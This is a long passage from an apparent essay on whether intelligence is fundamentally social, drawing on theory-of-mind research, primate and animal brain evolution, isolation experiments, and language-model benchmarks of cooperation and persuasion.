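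People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing rubber gloves to clear up spilt blood, although someone who ignores such a rule isn't cheating anyone. Defenders of Cosmides's view suggest that reasoning about hazards has its own procedure. In 2002, Valerie Stone, Cosmides and others described R.M., a patient with brain damage who solved about 70% of puzzles on safety rules but only about 39% of those on social exchange. People without brain damage did equally well on both. This difference is hard to explain if a single general process handles both kinds of rule, but the evidence comes from one patient with extensive damage. A second patient with the opposite pattern would make the case much stronger.

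Even if Cosmides is right that people have a specialised procedure for detecting cheats, detecting cheats is a small part of dealing with people, and the procedure wouldn't help much with comforting a friend. Rejecting her view doesn't show that social skill is fully general either. Relevance theory began as an account of how listeners understand speakers, and Sperber has argued elsewhere that this ability is specialised.

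### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

In *People Thinking about Thinking People* (2003), Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned the brains of adults reading two kinds of story. Some stories described a person with an outdated belief, such as a woman who looks in a drawer for her keys after her husband has moved them. Others described a photograph that was outdated because the scene had changed since it was taken. Both kinds require the reader to track a representation that no longer matches the world, but the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responded much more strongly to the stories about beliefs.

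Other researchers have questioned whether this area is used only for thinking about minds. Jason Mitchell reported in 2008 that it also responded when people shifted their attention to an unexpected place on a screen, with no other minds involved. The next year, Jonathan Scholz and colleagues found that activity peaked in slightly different places for thinking about beliefs and for shifting attention. The two tasks may therefore use neighbouring areas, but a scan can't show that thinking about beliefs requires this area and nothing else.

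Brain disorders and developmental conditions can provide stronger evidence when they impair one ability but not another. In *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985), Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll, Sally, who put a marble in a basket and left. Another doll, Anne, then moved it to a box. The children had to say where Sally would look for the marble. Twenty-three of 27 typically developing children correctly chose the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, although they had the highest average mental age of the three groups. Leslie and Laila Thaiss later found that autistic children who failed questions like this could often answer similar questions about out-of-date photographs.

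That looks like a specific difficulty with minds, but four of the children passed. Francesca Happé (1995) found that autistic children with higher verbal ability were more likely to pass. They had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about nine, compared with about four for other children. Some of those who passed may have worked out by general reasoning what other children grasp more directly. If so, a pass doesn't show whether a child has a specialised ability or has applied a general one with effort.

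A low score on the test also doesn't show that someone communicates badly. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as much detail as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When Crompton and others repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, all three kinds of chain did about equally well. Neither result fits the idea that autistic people simply lack social skill. The first suggests that measured social skill depends on a person's partners, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo argue about artificial agents.

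Williams syndrome, a rare condition caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7, can look like the reverse of autism because people who have it are often talkative and very friendly, even to strangers. They also typically have mild to moderate intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks. But when Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000) tested children with Williams syndrome on beliefs like Sally's, the children did no better than those with other intellectual disabilities. Wanting to be with people is different from understanding them, and being willing to go off with any stranger is itself a social problem.

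The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith had a more general objection to this kind of evidence. A genetic condition affects a brain from the beginning, and the rest of the brain develops around the difference, so we can't assume that such a brain is an ordinary one with one part removed and another intact. People with Williams syndrome, for example, often recognise faces well but seem to do so by an unusual method. Evidence from adults like R.M., who lost an ability after an injury, avoids this objection but usually comes from very few people.

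### Children and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing suitable tools. The social tests involved copying a demonstrated solution, following a gaze or a pointing finger, and working out what someone was trying to do.

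| Group | Physical tests passed | Social tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If children were simply more intelligent overall than chimpanzees, they should have been ahead on both sets of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which allow children to absorb the knowledge of the people around them. In 2010, they further analysed which scores went together within each species. The children's scores formed separate groups for spatial, physical and social tasks, so their social skill varied partly independently of their other skills. The chimpanzees' social and physical scores formed a single group, with spatial tasks separate.

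Critics such as David Leavens and Kim Bard object that the social tests were unfair. A human experimenter tested every participant, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who pointed at things and played copying games with them, whereas many of the apes were orphans living in sanctuaries. These differences may have affected the physical tests less, because a tool works the same way whoever hands it over. The result shows a large difference in social skill at this age, but not how much of that difference was present at birth.

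### A skill like reading

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn distinctively human social skills. She compares mind-reading to reading print. Literate adults have a patch of the brain that responds especially strongly to written words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a patch for reading, so learning to read must have changed how the patch responds. The area that Saxe and Kanwisher found might have become specialised in a similar way, through years of conversation about what people think and want.

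Heyes explains imitation by ordinary association. To copy a raised eyebrow, a child has to connect how the movement looks with how it feels, and she can't see her own face. Heyes thinks the child learns the connection from mirrors and from adults who copy her. If so, newborns shouldn't be able to imitate. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 11 gestures and other events to 106 infants, at up to four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants stuck out their tongues when an adult did, but just as often in response to other things.

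A study of twins supports her view of mind-reading. Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins on their understanding of beliefs and other mental states. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, so if genes explained why some children were better at this than others, identical twins should have been much more alike than fraternal twins, but they were hardly more alike. However, twin studies, like studies of g, concern differences between people, so genes that every child has could still build the basic ability.

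The strongest evidence against Heyes comes from infants too young to have learned much from conversation. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy where it really was, although she had last seen it somewhere else. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results.

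Heyes accepts that human infants inherit unusually strong general abilities to learn and remember, as well as a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Social interaction could still be a domain on her account. Reading, for example, is acquired by general learning, but it is specific knowledge that is of little use for tying knots. If mind-reading is similar, an agent that had always been alone would lack it but could have all the general abilities needed to learn it later.

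### Do better models have better manners?

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare many of them on the same tasks and train one on social tasks alone. Early results were hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 could answer a standard question about what someone believes is in a mislabelled bag they haven't looked inside. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the question so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 still said the person would believe the label. It may have learned the usual answer to a familiar puzzle.

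Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) no marks for theory of mind and GPT-5 (2025) full marks. The score for deduction also rose from zero to full marks, and the total score rose from 27% to 57%. Theory of mind therefore improved along with general reasoning, as one would expect if theory-of-mind questions like those about Mary and the mouldy crisps are mostly reasoning problems. But this is weak evidence of a pattern, because it comes from only two models and a part of the test worth two marks.

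*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests interaction itself, using 180 everyday situations in which two agents have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, and Leo may present only if she can't. Each situation has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. If Leo kindly offers to take over without asking whether Maya can attend, he will be wrong in one version.

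After the conversation, each agent separately records what they agreed. A program checks that the records match and that the plan works, and another language model checks that the conversation supports it. Kang and colleagues tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, always with the small model Qwen3-8B as the partner. Qwen3-8B itself succeeded on 20% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 81% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 83%, a difference of four tasks.

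Within a family of models, general progress seems to help. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger relative of the small model, succeeded on 55% of the tasks, and Qwen3.8-Max on 61%. But GPT-5.6 Luna, from 2026, succeeded on 52%, hardly more than GPT-4o, from 2024, at 51%. Luna was better at reaching plans that worked (74% against 62%) but worse at holding conversations that supported them (57% against 63%). This is some evidence that solving the problem and dealing with the partner are different skills. It isn't very strong, because a conversation could also fail the second check for non-social reasons, such as formatting instructions leaking into the dialogue.

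Pleasant conversation was a poor predictor of success. Another model rated how well each speaker had achieved its goal, and 36% of the conversations it rated at least 8 out of 10 failed the checks. Luna received a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, although Luna succeeded far less often.

Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations. After each of the model's turns, they asked it what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. They checked each plan in both worlds and rewarded a turn if the plans that followed it each suited their own world but not the other. For Leo, that might be the turn in which he asks Maya whether she can come. The model's success rate rose from 20% to 28%. With the same number of conversations, standard methods that rewarded only the final result reached at most 26%.

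Targeted training therefore helps, but the benefits were uneven. Success in agreeing on quantities, such as how many crates of apples to buy, rose from 30% to 52.5%, while success in dividing resources stayed at 17.5%. If the model had acquired a general social skill, we might expect more even improvement. Some of its original failures also weren't especially social. In one conversation, the untrained model wrote that two people's time slots overlapped when they were four minutes apart. The trained model identified the gap, but it could have done so by getting better at comparing times, without any improvement in social skill.

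Without social training, Qwen3.8-27B did about twice as well as the small model did after training. For these tasks, a better general model helped far more than a little social practice. That doesn't settle whether social skill is general, since the larger model presumably learned from a great deal of human conversation too.

### Winning people over with facts

Persuasion seems like a highly social skill, and Burnell and colleagues list it under social cognition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change towards the persuader's position, compared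 with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Number of people | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching reduced the gap but didn't close it. None of the people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

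Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was more persuasive than coached debaters, but its lead vanished when they restricted it to human speed and length. Without the restriction, the AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The restriction also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and models, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, more than the number of accurate claims did. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

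The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing a great deal and writing it down fast, neither of which is a specifically social skill. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did about as well as the amateurs who had come through the tournament. Perhaps they had practiced a narrower skill, talking to people in person, which didn't carry over to text.

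In the fourth experiment, the canvassers had a task closer to their usual work. Either a canvasser or an AI talked to people, who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

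Persuasion may still depend on more than facts. Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, and the link between claims and persuasion could have other causes. Even at human speed, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, so it almost certainly had some social skill. All the conversations were between strangers, and most lasted less than 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to people who know each other well. A parent trying to get a teenager to come home by midnight needs to know that particular teenager, and a long list of facts would probably not help.

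### Two places on a list

Of the two recent schemes for measuring artificial general intelligence, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate social component. They put theory of mind under reasoning, recognising emotions in faces under visual processing, and understanding how others feel under common sense. They did this because they took their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has no broad social ability.

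MacCann and colleagues would add emotional intelligence as a component. If Hendrycks and colleagues adopted it as their eleventh and kept the weights equal, it would make up about 9% of the total score, compared with 2% for theory of mind now. A system that reasoned perfectly but had no understanding of emotions would then fall further short of a full score.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, list social cognition as a composite of the basic faculties. A system with a poor memory should therefore struggle socially, since it will forget what people have told it. But a system could have every basic faculty and still combine them badly when dealing with people, so that it scored low on social cognition and high on the rest. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring each faculty separately, which would reveal this difference. Few good tests of social cognition exist yet. When Google DeepMind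 published the framework, Burnell and colleagues named social cognition as one of the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation, and the company launched a public competition to design tests for them.

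## Did intelligence evolve to deal with other animals?

The social intelligence hypothesis is that animals became intelligent because they had to deal with one another. The classic case for it is Humphrey's *The social function of intellect* (1976). Humphrey, a psychologist, was puzzled that apes solve problems in laboratories that take real reasoning, but their lives in the wild look easy. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that use resources but bring no benefit, so he asked what apes need their intelligence for.

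Humphrey questions the obvious explanation, that intelligence evolved to help animals get food. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, for example, but he thinks this takes knowledge more than reasoning. The researcher Teleki tried it himself and concluded that nobody could work out in advance which probe to use, where to put it in or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error, or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Once a group has a technique like this, its young can learn it without inventing anything, so Humphrey suspects that technology may even reduce the need for intelligence.

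Humphrey thinks the other members of the group are a harder problem. An ape benefits from keeping its group together, because the group protects the young while they learn from their elders. It also benefits from getting more food and mates than its companions. Its companions respond to whatever it does, so it has to plan ahead like a chess player. Humphrey came to this view while worrying about a colleague's monkeys, which lived in groups of eight or nine in cages with almost nothing to handle or explore. Then he noticed an infant pestering its mother, and a female sidling up to a male who was grooming another female, and decided that the monkeys had each other to explore.

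Competition within a group also means that no fixed level of intelligence is enough. Suppose getting termites takes an intelligence of 5 on an imaginary scale. An ape with a 6 gets no more termites than an ape with a 5. But if the cleverer of two rivals gets the mate, the 6 has an advantage, and the genes behind it spread until nearly everyone has a 6 and an ape needs a 7 to have an advantage. Humphrey calls this a "ratchet" and expects it to stop only when intelligence becomes too great a burden, perhaps because animals spend so long on their disputes that they have too little time to feed.

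If Humphrey is right, species with more complicated societies should be more intelligent. He admitted that wolves seemed less intelligent than their social lives would predict, and orang-utans more intelligent. He also admitted that there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

### Deception and the neocortex

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected cases of primates deceiving one another. In one, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up food, looked around and screamed. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food. Because of behaviour like this, the hypothesis is also called "Machiavellian intelligence". But according to *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998), the early evidence for it was anecdotal at best, and the available quantitative data better supported explanations based on finding food.

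Robin Dunbar set out to supply better figures. He measured the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He compared this with group size, because a larger group has more relationships to keep track of. In 36 primate genera (sets of closely related species), the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the relationship as:

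log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

N is the average group size and C is the neocortex ratio. A genus with a ratio of 2 should live in groups of about 13, and doubling the ratio multiplies the predicted group size by about ten. For humans, whose ratio is 4.1, the predicted group size is about 148, which is the source of the popular idea that people can maintain about 150 relationships.

Dunbar found that the neocortex ratio did not correlate with the share of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range or how hard a species has to work to extract its food. Other findings fit the Machiavellian version. Species with larger neocortices deceive one another more often, even after allowing for how much researchers have studied each species. In these species, a male's rank makes less difference to his mating success, perhaps because low-ranking males form alliances or win over females.

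Related species can make a correlation look stronger than it is. If the ancestor of all macaques had a large neocortex and lived in large groups, twenty macaque species are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. When Dunbar corrected for shared ancestry in a sample of 24 species, the neocortex ratio still accounted for a substantial share of the variation in group size, about 40%. The prediction for human group size is much less secure, because it extrapolates far beyond the data from other primates. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021) tried several statistical methods and got "wildly different numbers".

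Dunbar's more recent *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution* sorts primates into four grades, with average group sizes of about 3, 9, 17 and 35. He suggests that each increase in group size required new ways of holding the group together, such as wider grooming networks. But the overall relationship is weak here, since relative neocortex size accounts for less than 10% of the variation in group size under ordinary regression. Dunbar prefers a different method of fitting the line, for which he reports 75%. However, the correlation between two measurements doesn't depend on which line is fitted, so the higher figure is not evidence of a stronger relationship.

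Even if group size explains neocortex size, group size itself depends on ecology. Dunbar thinks a species' habitat determines how large its groups need to be, for instance because predators are common, and that a larger neocortex evolves to manage those groups.

### Fruit or company?

*Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that monogamous primates have the largest brains, and the other found that species in which both males and females have several mates do. Both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, which suggests that "social complexity" was flexible enough to fit almost any result.

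DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, therefore compared 144 species, about three times as many as in the larger of the two studies. After they allowed for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size and their measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

This has two possible explanations. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more memory and skill. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters may simply be better able to fuel a large brain. Only the first explanation implies that finding food selects for intelligence.

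Part of the disagreement with Dunbar is about which brain measurement matters. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022). Sociality tended to be associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, whereas diet tended to be associated with brain size relative to the body. DeCasien and colleagues studied the whole brain, so their result doesn't directly contradict a correlation between group size and the neocortex.

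Another difficulty is that evolution takes time, so a monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves recently may still have a fruit-eater's brain. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly brains adapt and takes account of how long each lineage has had its present way of life. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after controlling for body size.

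Among primates, switching to a diet of leaves was associated with smaller brains, possibly because a large gut takes energy that could otherwise support the brain. A shift from one male mating with several females who live apart to several males and females mating within a group was associated with larger brains. Over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, the model predicts a threefold difference in brain size between these two mating systems in species that don't live mainly on leaves. But a doubling of group size was associated with brains about 3% smaller. The kind of relationships an animal has may therefore matter more than how many companions it has.

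The pattern changes again outside the primates. *Why big brains?*, a comparison from 2021, linked brain size to diet and two measures of sociality in primates, but mainly to ecology in carnivores. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two wild populations of a single species of African cichlid fish. The populations live in similar habitats but differ in how social they are because shelters are more plentiful in one place than the other. The more social fish had larger brains. Ancestry is a much smaller problem when comparing populations of the same species, but the two populations could differ in other ways. A fish's brain might also grow larger during its lifetime because it has more neighbours, in which case the difference would not have evolved.

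### Puzzle boxes and magpies

A large brain is only indirect evidence of intelligence, so some researchers test what animals can do. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a steel-mesh box with food inside. The animals had to slide a bolt to open it, and 49 succeeded. Species with larger brains for their body size did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. Bears, which mostly live alone, opened the box about 70% of the time, and none of the mongooses or meerkats did.

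Humphrey wanted social competition to explain general intelligence, which it wouldn't do if it produced only skill with rivals. A defender of the social hypothesis could reply that outwitting rivals doesn't prepare an animal to open bolts, and may be right, but that would leave general intelligence unexplained. Still, a single mechanical puzzle is a narrow test, and a bear's paws and strength may suit it better than a meerkat's.

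Benjamin Ashton and colleagues (2018) found the opposite pattern within one species. They tested 56 wild Australian magpies from groups of 3 to 12 birds. The birds had to reach food by going round a transparent barrier, learn which colour marked food, learn again when that colour changed, and remember where food was. None of these tasks involved another bird, but magpies from larger groups did better on them. Females that scored well also raised more young, so natural selection could favour whatever made them good at the tasks.

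The link with group size was missing in the youngest magpies and appeared as they grew up. This suggests that living in a large group helps a magpie's mind develop, but not necessarily that magpies evolved intelligence for social reasons. The researchers did not move birds between groups, so something else about larger groups, such as better territories, might also explain the result. *The Social Relevance of Numbers*, a 2025 review, reports that among some fish, rodents and primates, animals from larger groups also perform better.

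### Dividing up the human brain

Correlations can't separate the causes of human brain growth, because only one surviving species has a human brain. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) instead built a mathematical model of how a woman's body divides its energy among her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction as she grows. A larger brain uses more energy but provides skills for obtaining it. The model includes four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with partners, competing against another individual, and competing as part of a group against another group.

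The model produced adult brains and bodies of human size when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% involved cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the basis of Humphrey's ratchet, contributed almost nothing. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, since people could rely on their partners' skills and save the energy a larger brain would need. The percentages describe the mix of challenges in the model, not the share of the human brain that each type produced.

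The results also depended on skills continuing to bring benefits as brains grew, which González-Forero and Gardner suggested culture may have made possible. So a challenge can be ecological even if people learn from one another how to meet it.

González-Forero revised the explanation in 2024 with a model that follows how brains evolve over many generations. The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In it, selection favoured having more mature ovarian follicles late in development, which increased fertility. Brains expanded because development linked brain size to the number of these follicles, not because selection favoured larger brains directly. This link arose when individuals faced a difficult ecology and, apparently, had cumulative culture.

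If this is correct, asking what large brains were for may be misleading, since a trait can grow because it is connected to another. Both models can show only how a human brain could have evolved, not how it did, and both depend on assumptions about how much skill a given amount of brain provides.

### Clever loners

Octopuses are hard for the social hypothesis to explain. Most live alone, many eat one another, and a mother often dies around the time her eggs hatch. Yet they use tools, find their way around and solve problems. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live on or near the seafloor, which generally has more food and variety than open water, had larger brains for their body size, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07).

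Sociable species did not have larger brains. The estimated effect of sociability was −0.26 (interval −0.60 to 0.17), so the data are compatible with a moderate negative effect or a small positive one. The estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so the large brains of solitary octopuses don't explain it. Adding a third category, for 11 species that seem to tolerate others nearby, barely changed the result for sociable species. But these categories are crude, and swimming in a shoal may require little understanding of others. The paper doesn't claim that living on the seafloor causes larger brains.

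They were testing a prediction from a mathematical model in which brains store useful knowledge but use energy. An animal can get knowledge from others or by trial and error, and either route can lead to a large brain if the knowledge brings in enough food. A letter in Inference (2021) describes African mole-rats as another possible example of the solitary route, because solitary species have larger brains than those that live in colonies. But Basava and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and intelligence overall, though mostly from studies of mammals and birds.

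Brain size is a poor guide to what an octopus can work out. In 2016, Jonas Richter and colleagues trained seven octopuses to get food from an L-shaped container, then put the container behind a barrier with a tight hole. To bring it through, the octopuses had to combine pulling with pushing or letting go. All seven succeeded, and they adapted quickly when the researchers changed the container's position or made the barrier opaque. This is good evidence of flexible learning, but it comes from a few animals working on versions of one problem. It doesn't show that an octopus could apply what it learned to a very different problem, and researchers have tested other species on a much wider range of tasks.

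The octopus still matters for the developmental claim. According to the letter in Inference, there is strong evidence that cephalopods learn individually and very little uncontroversial evidence that they learn from one another. A young octopus becomes a capable learner without parents or teachers, so at least this kind of mind doesn't need company to develop. Bears and orang-utans are weaker examples because their young spend years with their mothers.

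But an octopus still has to deal with other animals. It hunts crabs that try to escape and hides from fish that hunt it, and some biologists think that competition with fish drove the evolution of its intelligence. Some of its relatives also deceive members of their own species. A male cuttlefish may display a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body while imitating a female on the side facing a rival male. So although cephalopods show that an animal can become clever without companions, they don't show that it can do so without having to deal with other animals.

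### Is there one intelligence to explain?

All these comparisons assume that an animal that is good at solving one kind of problem is likely to be good at solving others. If animals instead have a separate mechanism for each kind, social competition might improve the one for dealing with rivals and leave the rest unchanged.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence on whether animals that do well on one test tend to do better than others of their species on other tests, as people do. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with a general intelligence, but that researchers still need to show that the statistical factor behind the scores is an ability to reason and learn. The chimpanzees described earlier are one case consistent with a general intelligence, because their social and physical scores formed a single group.

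A similar pattern can appear across species. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behavior tended to have many reports of the others. This is consistent with a general ability that helps animals both deal with rivals and find food. If such an ability exists, it will be difficult to tell which of these uses it evolved for.

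The review attracted 28 commentaries, several of them sceptical. One objection was that positive correlations among all the tests don't establish a single general ability. A hungry or bold animal may do better on every test that offers food, even if each test requires a different mental skill. The correlations may also be weak. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled results from many studies of animals and found an average correlation between tasks of only about .19.

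Burkart and colleagues also argue that some abilities which look like built-in mechanisms are skills an animal has practised until they became automatic. They favour a cultural explanation of general intelligence, in which young animals build their skills with the help of others. These would include even skills for finding food, so the explanation is neither purely social nor purely ecological.

### From an origin to a requirement

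Even if Humphrey is right that apes became intelligent by competing with one another, they could still use that intelligence for other things. Primate hands probably evolved to grasp branches, but people also use them to play the piano. Humphrey himself believes that the intelligence people evolved for social life later produced philosophy and science. The shipwrecked woman could likewise work out the tides with a brain that evolved for gossip and rivalry.

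The origin of an ability may show in how it works. Humphrey suggests that people tend to treat the world as if it could respond to them. A gambler keeps betting on red because it has lost so often, as though the roulette wheel would eventually give in. People also bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. If he is right, this tendency is useful for understanding human reasoning, but it leads to errors, and a general agent would do better without it.

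Humphrey's account also gives a reason to doubt that other minds are essential. He proposes testing an animal's social skill with a partner that could be a machine programmed to respond to what the animal does. He thinks gardeners interact with plants, and potters with clay, in a somewhat similar way, because each adjusts to the other. On this view, intelligence is useful for problems that change as one tries to solve them, and other animals are only one source of such problems. However, plants don't become harder to grow because gardeners have become cleverer, so they can't drive the evolutionary ratchet in which each gain in intelligence creates pressure for more.

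The inference also fails in the other direction, because an animal whose brain evolved for finding food might still need company to learn how to use it. Termite fishing is a way of getting food, but a young chimpanzee learns it among older ones that already know how. A chimpanzee that grew up alone in a forest full of termites might never discover it, even if every gene involved had spread because it helped its ancestors eat.

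## What becomes of minds that grow up without company?

A chimpanzee that never learned to fish for termites could still be clever in other ways. The developmental claim implies that a solitary upbringing does more harm than the loss of one such skill. Bolotta and Dumas (2021) defend a recent version of the claim in *Social Neuro AI*. They call social interaction the "dark matter" of AI and argue that researchers have largely ignored it even though it is essential to advanced cognitive ability.

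Their main premise is Heyes's view that children acquire theory of mind through social interaction. They say children acquire the ability to reflect on their own behaviour and justify it to others in the same way. They therefore object to treating social behaviour as a side effect of a solitary thinker's intelligence, which they think most reinforcement learning researchers do. They also describe many animals that learn from one another, such as red squirrels, which got better at opening hickory nuts if they had watched an experienced squirrel. But the animal examples support only the practical claim.

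The paper ends more cautiously, calling the intelligence of individuals "tightly connected" with intelligence between them, "especially in humans". In a later essay for Psychology Today, *Social intelligence Arises Between Minds*, Dumas made the bolder claim that without the social dimension "certain forms of intelligence simply cannot arise". He began the essay by noting that AI systems can translate a hundred languages, predict protein structures and beat chess grandmasters, although he thinks none has ever truly interacted with another mind.

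So the prediction depends on which forms of intelligence he means. If they include reasoning and planning, children and animals deprived of company should be bad even at problems that don't involve others. To test this, we need to look at general problem-solving, language and theory of mind separately.

### What else isolation takes away

Nobody could ethically raise children in isolation as an experiment, and it may not even be possible to take away company and nothing else. A baby's parents keep her company, but they also feed her, comfort her, talk to her and give her things to play with. If a child does badly without them, the loss of any of these could be the reason.

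This is why the most famous cases prove little. Victor, a boy of about twelve, came out of the woods in Aveyron, France, in 1800 and never learned to speak more than a few words. California authorities discovered Genie in 1970, when she was thirteen and had spent most of her life shut in one room. She later learned many words but not ordinary English grammar. Victor may have had a disability before he was alone, and it may even have been why his family abandoned him. Genie's father had beaten her for making noise. Nobody knows how either child would have developed in a normal home.

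Studies of larger groups are more useful, partly because different groups lacked different things.

| Group | Companions | Responsive care | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys reared in isolation | None within reach | None | Not applicable |
| Children in Romanian institutions | Many other children | Little | Little |
| Deaf children whose parents don't sign | Family and often friends | Usually normal | Often little for years |
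| Red-footed tortoises in the wild | Few | None | Not applicable |

### Monkeys in separate cages

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reared rhesus monkeys in isolation. A teaching slide from Columbia University summarises the results. Monkeys that spent 6 to 12 months alone were physically healthy but "behaviorally devastated". Those with a surrogate mother escaped the most extreme symptoms, and contact with other young monkeys relieved further symptoms. Isolation after the age of 18 months did not have these effects.

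The surrogate mother was a dummy, often covered in cloth. It couldn't respond to the infant, so it provided no social interaction. Some of the worst damage must therefore have come from having nothing to cling to rather than from the absence of another mind.

The monkeys' ability to learn suffered much less than their social behaviour. In 1969, Harlow, Schiltz and Harlow reported that isolated monkeys did about as well as others on standard learning tasks once they had got used to the testing apparatus. Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz (1973), in *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning*, compared monkeys from enriched environments with monkeys reared in partial isolation, which usually meant a cage from which an animal could see and hear others but not touch them. The two groups did equally well at learning which of two objects hid food and at briefly remembering where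 food was. But the enriched monkeys did better on complex oddity problems, in which an animal has to choose the object that doesn't match the rest.

That could be a real effect of company on reasoning, but the enriched monkeys had more than company. They also did better when tested in their home environment than in an adjoining room, so even a short move could lower an animal's score. A monkey that has grown up alone and is easily frightened might fail a hard problem because it is too agitated to pay attention.

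An experiment with rats supports the same conclusion. Hitt and Gerall, in *Simple and complex learning in rats reared socially or in isolation*, found that isolated rats were hyperactive. They responded faster than their littermates when a task had only one response, but did worse when responses competed with each other. Rats from both groups made far fewer errors on the task with competing responses when they had more experience of the testing situation. These results are easier to explain by over-excitement than by an inability to learn.

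Isolation may still change how an animal learns. Beauchamp, Gluck and colleagues (1991), in *Associative processes in differentially reared rhesus monkeys*, taught nine isolated and six socially reared adults that a tone came before something startling, then presented a light along with the tone. The socially reared monkeys learned little about the light, presumably because they could already predict the startling event from the tone, but the isolated monkeys did learn about it. The isolated monkeys could evidently form new associations, but were worse at ignoring a redundant signal. This is a difference in non-social learning. However, fifteen monkeys are a small sample, and the experiment can't show which part of their upbringing caused the difference.

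### A lottery for foster care

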